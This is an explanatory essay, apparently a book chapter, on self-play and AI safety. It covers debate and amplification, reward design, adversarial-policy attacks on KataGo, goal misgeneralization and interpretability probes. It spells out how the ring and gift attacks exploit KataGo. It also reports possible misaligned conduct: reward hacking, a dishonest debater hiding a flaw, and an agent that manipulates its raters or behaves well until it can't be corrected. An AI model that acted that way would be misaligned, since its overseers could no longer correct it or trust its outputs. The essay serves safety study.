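A person who can't follow a long proof can't judge which of two proofs is better. Two proposals use the structure of self-play to help with this problem. In iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano developed, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The combined answer should be better than the model could produce alone. The model then learns to give that answer directly, and the next round starts with copies of the improved model.

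Christiano compared amplification to AlphaGo Zero, whose network learns to predict the choices of a search that uses that network. In both cases, a slow process built from many calls to a model produces the training data for a better model, with no outside expert. But every game of Go ends in a win or loss, which corrects the network's estimates of who will win. Amplification has no such check, so its answers could agree with one another and still be wrong, as the scores in Samuel's checkers program could. Errors can also build up: if an answer needs ten parts and each is right 99% of the time, all ten are right about 90% of the time. With a hundred parts, this falls to about 37%.

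Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the idea in 2018 on five small computing problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. It worked nearly as well as training on the correct answers. In these tests, a program split up the problems, and the way to split them was already known. The results therefore support the training loop but are little evidence about whether people could split up a question about, for example, economic policy.

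Debate is closer to ordinary self-play. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two copies of a model argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. Suppose one recommends a holiday in Bali, and the other objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The first replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge only has to decide whether this last claim is true, rather than compare every possible holiday. A debater can defeat a bad argument by exposing one flaw, just as a game search can reject a move after finding one strong reply.

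Debate differs from Go because a judge picks the winner and can be persuaded to pick the wrong one. Self-play would then train the debaters to be persuasive instead of right. Honest debaters also need to find the flaws in their opponents' arguments. Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 how a dishonest debater could make an argument so long that its opponent knows it contains a mistake but can't find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed rules in 2025 under which the honest side needs about as much computation as the dishonest one, but their proof assumes that small errors in parts of the argument don't change the answer much.

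Experiments have given debate some support. Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind (2024) found that debate also beat advice from a single model assigned to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. But debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters could read something the judge couldn't. The evidence is mixed for the case that matters most for supervising stronger systems, where the judge has all the information but lacks the skill to use it.

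### Rewards from the world instead

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton want to rely much less on human judgement. They expect future agents to become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. They object that human raters judge an action before anyone has seen what it leads to, so an agent can't learn a strategy that the raters undervalue. For example, a reward based on commentators' first reactions to move 37 might have taught AlphaGo not to play it.

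Their alternative is a reward based on measured consequences. An agent helping someone get fit could be rewarded according to the person's heart rate, sleep and number of steps. Turing Post summarises the idea as rewards "grounded in consequences, not click‑worker opinions". The user still sets the goal and gives feedback on progress, which a network uses to select the measurements that count towards the reward.

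A measured consequence is still a proxy. An agent rewarded for steps could recommend long walks to someone with an injured knee. Silver and Sutton answer that users would complain and the reward would then change. The same remedy worked in Atari, and it fails in the same way if the user doesn't notice the harm in time.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful future systems will probably have more in common with MuZero than with today's language models, but he thinks nobody knows, even in outline, how to make such agents follow instructions or care about people. Developers normally watch an agent, correct its reward when it misbehaves and train it again. Byrnes expects this to eventually fail catastrophically. An agent that earns reward from people's approval has a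 reason to manipulate them, and a sufficiently capable one could behave well until nobody could correct it.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, he adds that programmers write these reward functions in code, which can't convey an intention the way a sentence can. He also doubts that using AI systems to supervise other AI systems, as debate does, will help with such agents. He thinks the problem may be solvable, because people also learn from rewards in the brain and some of them develop good values.

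A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway, because an agent that games its rewards will never become extremely capable. That is plausible for faults like the boat's, which make a product useless, but less convincing for the robot gripper, whose trick earned approval. Commercial pressure removes the faults that customers and developers can see, and Byrnes is mostly worried about the ones they can't. The game-playing record supports his view that much depends on someone noticing. These agents can't be used to test his stronger claim, because none of them had any way to resist correction.

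Silver is now trying to build such agents. Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026) reports that he left DeepMind for his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. The company is based in London and was registered in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. It aims to build "superlearners" that use trial and error to surpass human intelligence in many fields. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (April 2026), Silver argues that training agents in simulation lets people see how they behave.

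Because these agents were trained in simulation, people saw the boat going in circles and the hide-and-seek agents surfing on boxes before either could do any damage. But surfing appeared only after about 380 million games, so anyone who had stopped watching earlier would have missed it. A simulation also shows only what an agent does with the opportunities that the simulation's programmers included. For example, a simulated office without a working email system can't show whether an agent would send misleading emails.

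The claim is also in tension with the case for rewards grounded in the world. A simulator of Go is exact, but a simulator of people trying to get fit depends on its designers' assumptions about how people respond to advice. An agent trained there learns to improve the heart rates of simulated people. Silver's argument is therefore strongest for games and for machines whose physics is well understood, and weakest where the consequences depend on how people react.

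## Why can a superhuman player lose to a simple trick?

A program can have exactly the right reward, as Go programs do, and still fail badly. The open-source Go program KataGo wins far more reliably than any human, but a strong amateur who knows the right plan can beat it repeatedly. Someone who has played Go for a few months could probably stop that plan.

### Average strength and exploitability

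A rating measures how well a player does on average against the opponents it has met. Exploitability measures how badly it does against the opponent best suited to beating it:

exploitability of π = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v.

Here π is the player's policy, u(σ, π) is the average result an opponent with policy σ gets against it, and v is the result the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly.

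Suppose someone plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against opponents who choose at random, this player breaks even, just as a perfect player would. But an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average score of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Since v is 0 in this game, the exploitability is 0.25.

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can calculate the best opponent for a Go program. Researchers can instead train an opponent to beat the program, and its results set a lower bound on the program's exploitability. If the trained opponent plays each colour equally often and wins 97% of its games, its average score is 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. The program's exploitability is then between 0.94 and the maximum of 1. An agent trained this way against one fixed opponent is called an adversarial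 policy.

### What self-play guarantees

In two-player games like these, an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, point out that idealised forms of self-play, such as fictitious self-play, provably converge to an equilibrium. But the proof for fictitious self-play assumes that each new version of the player is the best possible reply to the mixture of all earlier versions. Convergence is also guaranteed only for the mixture, not for the latest version, and only as the number of rounds grows without limit.

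Large training runs break all of these conditions. AlphaZero trained against its latest network and then played with that network alone. Each update changed the weights slightly, based on the positions that happened to come up, and was far from a best possible reply. Training like this can stop at a local equilibrium, where no small change helps but a very different style of play would win. Tesauro warned in 1995 that self-play without dice could settle on a bad strategy in this way.

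Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Wojciech Czarnecki and others that cycles like rock-paper-scissors become rarer in games such as Go as the players get better. If so, a superhuman program should beat all weaker players.

### Robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) looked for such weaknesses in simulated sports. In one, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. Both had learned by self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions of each other, for at least 680 million time steps. The researchers then froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for only 20 million time steps. The new blocker could learn from the runner's actions but had no access to its network.

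The new blocker never learned to stand up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without touching it. To find out why, the researchers gave the runner a fixed, false reading of the blocker's position, so the runner could no longer see what the blocker was doing. The table shows how often the runner won.

| | Normal blocker | Blocker on the ground |
|---|---|---|
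| Runner sees the blocker | 53% | 14% |
| Runner doesn't see the blocker | 22% | 99% |

The runner did worse against a normal blocker when it couldn't see its opponent. But it was almost unbeatable when it couldn't see the new blocker, so the new blocker must have been winning by affecting what the runner saw, rather than by getting in its way.

Odd behaviour alone wasn't enough, since blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of their games. The trick also worked less well in sumo, where a wrestler who falls over loses. The attacker knelt in the middle of the ring, and one opponent fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it. Against two others, the attacker did worse than normal opponents did.

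When the researchers trained the runner further against the new blocker, the blocker's win rate dropped to about 10%. They then trained another blocker against the improved runner. It won at least as often as the first had, this time by lying where the runner would trip over it.

These robots were clumsy by human standards, so a more capable agent might not have had their weaknesses. Wang and colleagues therefore chose a target they expected to be unusually hard to exploit.

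### Training an attacker against KataGo

KataGo learns and chooses its moves much as AlphaZero does. Wang and colleagues estimate that it becomes superhuman at about 128 simulations per move.

The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, so that it wouldn't learn to imitate KataGo. In ordinary self-play, the search uses the player's own network to predict the opponent's replies. The attacker's search instead used KataGo's network for KataGo's turns. Unlike minimax, it could therefore choose a move that would be terrible against the best reply, as long as KataGo was unlikely to find that reply.

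An untrained attacker would lose nearly every game against KataGo at full strength, so training began against an early, weak version and moved on to a stronger one each time the attacker won more than half its games. Once the attacker could beat KataGo's latest network playing without search, the researchers gradually let KataGo search more, up to 131,072 simulations per move, compared with the attacker's 600.

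The first attack depended on the scoring rules. The attacker secured one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. KataGo, playing without search, passed because it evaluated the position as won. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game. Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them before counting. Under the computer rules, they stayed on the board, so KataGo got no points for the areas around them and lost.

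This is arguably a technicality, although KataGo had trained under these rules. Its network predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move from losing by about 86 points. But the attack failed once KataGo used as few as 32 simulations per move. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers kept that rule in place and trained a new attacker, which won by capturing stones, so its success did not depend on how the computer counted territory. Its training took the equivalent of 2,223 days on a single V100 graphics chip, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

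### The ring

In Go, connected stones form a group, and the empty points next to them are the group's liberties. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties.

The attacker places a small group that looks dead in an area KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones connect into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere. Finally, the attacker captures the ring by filling its last liberties, which is usually enough to win the game.

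In one game the team analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The attacker began the inner group on move 20 and started surrounding the ring on move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move at any time until move 189. Its estimate typically stays above 99% for most of a game and often collapses just one move before the capture.

KataGo's main developer, David Wu, suggested that networks like KataGo's struggle to judge groups that loop back on themselves. One possible reason is that they add up liberties by passing totals from each stone to its neighbours. This would give the right count for almost every group, but in a ring the totals could travel all the way around and be counted twice.

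Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring shape causes the error. They changed a single stone in a position from a real game, which broke the ring without changing the best moves or the fate of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This is good evidence that the ring causes the error, but it doesn't establish how the network makes that error.

The attack worked even when KataGo searched far more than it needs to beat any human:

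| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

A novice on the team beat the attacker, which ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, after more than 2,300 public games on the KGS server. So a novice can beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice. At least one such cycle exists even when one of the players is superhuman.

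The same attacker, without further training, won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the attacker's search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's, and even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

People can use the plan more effectively. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on KGS, and won again after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Other players have used the plan against the programs FineArt and Sai. People can exploit this weakness repeatedly, unlike the misjudgement that Lee Sedol's move 78 exploited in one game.

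### Was it a fair test?

Deeper search helps KataGo against this trick but does not fully protect it. An expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 simulations per move and found the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 simulations, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten. But as the attacker trained against deeper search, it began to set up the trap earlier, on average 8.4 moves before the capture instead of 6.4. In five positions from games against a stronger KataGo, even a billion simulations did not produce a correct move. Ten million simulations already take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

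In the ring attack, both sides play a normal game and KataGo builds the ring itself. Another objection, that such positions are unnatural, applies better to the work of Li-Cheng Lan and others at about the same time as Wang and colleagues. They misled KataGo by adding two moves to the board, including one that KataGo would not have played, and no real opponent can choose KataGo's moves. Rings are rare in ordinary games, which may explain why KataGo never learned to judge them, but an opponent can still set out to create one. The flaw matters less to people who use KataGo to review their own games, because they will probably never come across it.

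Results against other programs make it unlikely that the weakness was unique to KataGo. Wang and colleagues also describe work by Finbarr Timbers and others, who trained an attacker against a copy of AlphaZero. The attacker won 90% of its games when the copy played without search and 65% when the copy used 800 simulations per move.

### Could the developers fix it?

Wu began retraining KataGo in December 2022. He started about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings, including many that he had prepared by hand. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 test games against a new network that used 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 simulations per move. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the ring attack was much harder to fix than the passing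 attack.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They wanted a program that didn't make losing mistakes a human would avoid and that took a lot of computation to attack. They thought Go should be one of the easier settings for this because the programs are already far better than people, attackers can only make legal moves, and a person can easily explain to a novice how to stop the ring attack.

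The first defence was KataGo's own retraining. The December 2023 network had trained on rings more than twice as much as the May 2023 network, but new attackers beat it in two ways. One used a variation on the ring. The other, the "gift attack", got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo could normally have captured one stone back, but Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position, and the attacker arranged the stones so that this rule blocked the recapture. The attacker could then revive a dead group. This is surprising because KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule. Wu added positions from both attacks to the training in February 2024, but another attacker beat the May 2024 network with a larger, longer ring.

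For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training the attacker for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. KataGo soon beat each attacker more than 95% of the time when it used 256 simulations per move. But the attacker trained in the ninth round could still beat the final network. A separate attacker that had never played the networks from the earlier rounds could also beat it, and training that attacker took less than 5% as much computing as training the defended network.

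The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that it might therefore learn a way of judging groups that works only locally. The team trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It won two of three games against professionals. One game exposed a weakness in a complicated opening pattern, and *Adversarial policies in Go* notes that KataGo had needed training on hand-made positions to fix the same weakness. The new program also lost to the ring attack.

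| Defended program | Attack | Program's simulations per move | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
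| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, for example, the separate attacker almost never won once the program searched more deeply. But the trained networks seem to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. People see little difference between the rings and can defend against all of them in the same way.

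The transformer's losses show that the weakness can appear without convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. The evidence fits that explanation, but they say the cause could also be deep learning more generally. To find out which is right, researchers would need to attack a strong Go program that learned in some other way.

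Training against many more kinds of attack might work, but it currently takes a lot of computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues also suggest methods like DeepNash's, or populations of agents such as AlphaStar's league with its exploiters, but they did not test either in Go.

The weakness was still considered an open problem at the end of 2025. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cites the attacks on KataGo as evidence that superhuman programs remain imperfect. It studies programs that search only the relevant part of the board to prove whether a group of stones can survive. Like the proof for checkers, such a proof covers every possible reply, including an attacker's, but it applies only to one local problem rather than a whole game.

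### What average results leave out

Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's rating at about 4,500 with 512 simulations per move, compared with 3,845 for the top human. Under the usual formula, KataGo would win about 98% of its games against that human, and a 17-kyu player would have practically no chance against KataGo. Yet an attacker of about 17-kyu strength won 97% of its games against KataGo running with eight times as many simulations. A rating reduces strength to a single number, so even one that is accurate for normal opponents can be completely wrong for an unusual one.

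Playing more test games of the same kind is an inefficient way to find such a weakness. Suppose a fatal position comes up in one of every 100,000 ordinary games. A test of 1,000 games would miss it 99% of the time, and even a tester who knew about it might decide it hardly mattered. But an opponent who can steer the game towards that position can win most games. Like OpenAI Five in its public games, KataGo doesn't learn from its defeats, so the same plan keeps working.

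These experiments show that a system can be strong on average and still have such weaknesses. Training an attacker against the system is a better test, because people had used KataGo since 2019 and, as far as the team knew, nobody had exploited these flaws. The experiments don't measure how common such weaknesses are in other systems, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

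A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers from rounds five, six and eight did badly against the networks they had trained to beat, which made those networks look safer. The ninth-round attacker then beat the same networks, even when the networks searched deeply. The earlier attackers had probably got stuck. Researchers who report finding no attack should therefore also report how much computing they used to look for one.

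## Can people tell what a trained player has learned to pursue?

KataGo lost to the ring attack because it misjudged positions, but it was still playing to win. A trained agent can also fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, even though its training reward was correct. This is called goal misgeneralization. It can happen when two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training. The reward then can't favour one over the other, and the designers find out which one the agent learned only when the goals lead to different behaviour in a new situation.

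In specification gaming, by contrast, the reward itself is wrong and the agent scores highly on it, as the boat in CoastRunners did. An agent may also stop working in a new situation, which researchers call a capability failure.

| | Is the reward right? | Does the agent act skilfully? | Does it earn a high reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | No | Yes | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralization | Yes | Yes | Only in training |
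| Capability failure | Yes | Only in training | Only in training |

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that specification gaming and goal misgeneralization can occur together. Suppose designers reward a delivery robot for every parcel it leaves at a door, even if the parcel is broken, and every door in training is red. The robot may learn to throw parcels at red doors.

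### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the right-hand end of each level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

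The agent did sometimes touch the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and also tested the agent with an invisible coin. The agent earned nearly the same reward as when the coin was visible, so it had probably been hitting the coin by accident.

Langosco and colleagues then trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin in the test. This is surprising because learning the right goal added so little reward. An agent that ran to the end of every level and missed every moved coin would still have averaged 9.8 points out of 10. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

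Varied training helped less in a maze where the agent, a mouse, had to find a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent kept going there after the researchers moved the cheese. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, but the agent still relied partly on location until the region was quite large. Designers also need to know what to vary, and they would have little reason to move the coin unless they already suspected that its position mattered.

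*CoinRun* (2023) reports a different remedy, a program called ACE that learned the right goal even though the coin was always at the end in the levels where it was rewarded. ACE kept learning in the test levels, without information about rewards. This is an easier problem than the original one, because ACE could learn from levels where the coin and the end were in different places.

### Gems, keys and a wall that wasn't solid

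In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of the 102 trials they counted. Nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so whether this was a mistake depends on what the designers intended.

A third game had keys and chests. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its keys in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because the agent came across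 keys more often than it earned rewards.

An agent's value function is an obvious place to look for its goal. The researchers ran the CoinRun agent's value function on 950 images, with and without a coin. The predicted value was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The value function seemed to respond to the wall next to the coin's usual position, so one might guess that the agent was trying to reach the wall.

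To test this, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall. The predicted value peaked just before the wall, but all 114 times the agent kept running right and went through it. The policy and the value function had learned different stand-ins for the coin. Someone who inspected only the value function would have seen that something was wrong but predicted the wrong behaviour.

### When the new situation comes from the agent itself

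The designers of these tests set out to produce the failure, but Shah and colleagues also describe a case that nobody had planned. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training a bot that knew the order often accompanied it. The agent learned to follow the bot. When the bot visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it and collected repeated penalties, even though its inputs included its recent rewards. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which lowered its score much less.

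In another of their games, apples earned reward, monsters reduced it, and a shield destroyed a monster on contact. The researchers trained an agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always around and shields were useful. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on games of 100 steps didn't make this mistake. The first agent had created the unfamiliar situation itself by destroying the monsters, without anyone changing the rules or moving anything.

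Such failures can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples of working out sums with two unknown numbers, each of which required asking for the unknown values first. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?"

They acknowledge designing many of their examples to show the problem, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens in practice.

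### Is "goal" the right word?

A sceptic could object that the CoinRun agent has no goal, only a learned habit of pressing "right" and jumping when something is in the way.

Shah and colleagues call an agent's behaviour consistent with a goal if we can view it as performing some task well. By their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent is capable of the intended task in a new situation but its behaviour there fits a different task. They count an agent as capable if it could learn the task with a little extra training. The definition doesn't require the network to represent the goal internally or want anything.

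Langosco and colleagues tried to measure the difference between a goal and a habit. They compared two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d), summed over fixed rules d

The first explanation assumes the agent is trying to reach some goal, and the second assumes it follows a fixed rule, such as "turn left at a wall". The weights η express how plausible each goal or rule is before the agent's behaviour is observed. If the first sum is larger, the behaviour counts as goal-directed.

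The researchers tested this on a 20 by 20 grid. One set of paths always led to where the goal used to be. A goal explained these paths better than a rule, with a negative log probability of 14.1 against 30 (lower is better). Another set wandered at random until it met a memorised route, and the rule was a slightly better explanation, at 69 against 72. The method therefore separated goal misgeneralization from capability failure. But the researchers generated the paths with a program rather than taking them from trained agents, and they say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

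Keeping the word also has a practical use, because it distinguishes two problems that would look alike if both were called bad habits. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned model of the world. A more accurate model should reduce capability failures, but if the agent's estimate of what is rewarding is wrong, a more accurate model could also make it better at pursuing the wrong thing.

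These replies justify using "goal" to describe behaviour, but they don't show that anything inside the CoinRun network represents the end of the level as something to reach. Researchers have to look inside the network to investigate that.

### When AlphaZero learned what people know

Deep Blue's tables listed the value of each feature, but the numbers inside AlphaZero's network have no labels. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes to search those numbers for human chess concepts. A probe is a simple formula, trained separately from the network to predict a fact about the position from the activations, the numbers that one layer of the network produces. Some of the concepts came from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation function, and the researchers wrote another 116, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

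For concepts with a range of values, they measured success as

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c is the true value, ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For Stockfish's overall evaluation, the score was very low early in training. From 64,000 training steps onwards, it was above 0.75 after ten layers.

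The researchers also tested how well the concepts predicted AlphaZero's own estimate of who was winning. Together, these measurements give a rough timetable for a run of a million steps:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| About 16,000 | The difference in pieces began to predict AlphaZero's estimates |
| About 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility began to predict them too |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | AlphaZero adopted standard openings |
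| About 128,000 | The values of the pieces settled close to those people use |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, studied games between versions from different stages of training before he saw these results. He thought the version at 16,000 steps misjudged the value of pieces and that later versions differed mainly in how well they evaluated attacks on the king. His assessment broadly matches the timetable, so the probes were probably detecting something that mattered for play.

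AlphaZero sometimes learned different preferences in different training runs. After the opening moves known as the Ruy Lopez, two runs gave about 90% of the probability to one reply, and two others gave nearly as much to a different one. The runs had the same reward and training method but different random starting weights. Both replies are good, so the difference did no harm, but it shows that the reward and training method don't fully determine what a network learns.

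McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes measure only correlation. They did not change the network's activations to see whether its moves changed. A probe for king safety may succeed because the network uses king safety, or because it uses something else that usually goes with it. Changing the position doesn't easily show which is true, because a change that removes one concept usually alters others too. Changing the activations directly may put the network into a state that never arises in play.

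### Can grandmasters learn AlphaZero's ideas?

Those probes could find only concepts that somebody had already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new ones. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, and compared the line that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. For each concept, they looked for a list of weights v, most of them zero, such that

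v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the network's activations along the chosen line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. The weights then describe something that the chosen line has more of.

Many such lists mean little, so the team kept a concept only if examples of it could teach an earlier version of AlphaZero to choose the right moves in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because those concepts didn't fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

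The researchers also shifted AlphaZero's activations in the direction of v to test whether such weights affect its play. AlphaZero then solved more puzzles that called for the concept. This result is more than a correlation, but the test used strategic themes that people had already labelled, so it supports the method more than it supports any particular new concept.

Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the new concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

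| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, but each solved only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so the last grandmaster's improvement amounts to one puzzle. No comparison group studied unrelated positions, so some of the gains could come from practice or from easier puzzles in the second test.

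In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to the same square. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called this "clever". The grandmaster had solved no puzzles on that concept before the training, but solved two of four new ones afterwards. Another concept involved using extra space instead of hurrying to win back material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one such position before the training but rejected it in a similar position afterwards.

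A grandmaster can also choose AlphaZero's move without understanding the reason for it. The concepts are lists of weights without names, and the grandmasters had to guess from a few examples what the positions had in common.

Schut and colleagues found that AlphaZero sometimes chose a slow plan when it was winning, whereas people often simplify the position to finish the game safely. This difference in style is easier to explain, because AlphaZero's training included no penalty for taking longer to win. As with AlphaGo's narrow victories, people can understand this better from the objective than from the moves.

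### Networks that look ahead without a search

AlphaZero's network could detect some threats one move ahead, according to McGrath and colleagues. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network can look further ahead without search. They studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, which keeps separate activations for each square of the board. In positions where Leela found a single best line, a probe of these activations predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

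The team also used activation patching, which means replacing some of the network's activations with ones from a different chess position and measuring how much its choice of move changes. Patching the activations for the squares where later moves in the line would land had an unusually large effect. They also found parts of the network that carried information from the squares of later moves back to those of earlier ones. Leela therefore used information about future moves to choose the current one.

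Jenner and colleagues tested Leela on puzzles that were hard to solve without looking ahead. They call their result an existence proof, so it doesn't establish how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, but that this depends heavily on the position.

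Finding a good line inside the network is also not enough to predict its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether look-ahead had failed or been overridden. It concludes that learned priors, the network's general expectations about which moves are good, can override look-ahead. Someone who found the winning line in Leela's activations might therefore wrongly expect Leela to play it.

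*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The agent had no built-in search and, unlike MuZero, no separate model of the game. The researchers used probes to find plans in its activations and followed how the plans formed. They then altered the activations and confirmed that the plans affected the agent's actions.

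The plans appeared at about the same stage of training as the agent's ability to play better when given more computing time, which is another sign of planning. The agent's learned method looked much like bidirectional search, which works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal at once. This comparison is a qualitative judgement and doesn't fully describe the agent's algorithm.

Such plans could let people see what an agent is about to do, but they don't necessarily reveal its goal. Suppose every target in training were in a corner. An agent that had learned to push boxes onto targets and one that had learned to push boxes into corners would form the same plans. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to move the targets, as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin.

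## What if mistakes during training cause real harm?

A game-playing agent learns largely from its mistakes. These use up only computing time, and its moves affect nothing outside the game. Its simulator follows the rules exactly, and the agent can start again after a loss and play as many games as computing time allows.

A robot learning to carry parcels through a hospital has none of these advantages. If it falls down the stairs, someone has to repair it. It can practise only in real time, and it may collide with a patient.

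Suppose the robot needed as many trials as TD-Gammon, which played 1.5 million training games, and one trial in 10,000 ended in a serious accident. That would mean 150 accidents. The rate would probably be higher at first, because an untrained agent acts more or less at random.

Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without harmful trials. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) explains why ordinary reinforcement learning can't do this. An agent with no prior knowledge and no model of the world learns to avoid a disastrous action only after trying it or a similar one.

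### Setting a limit on harm

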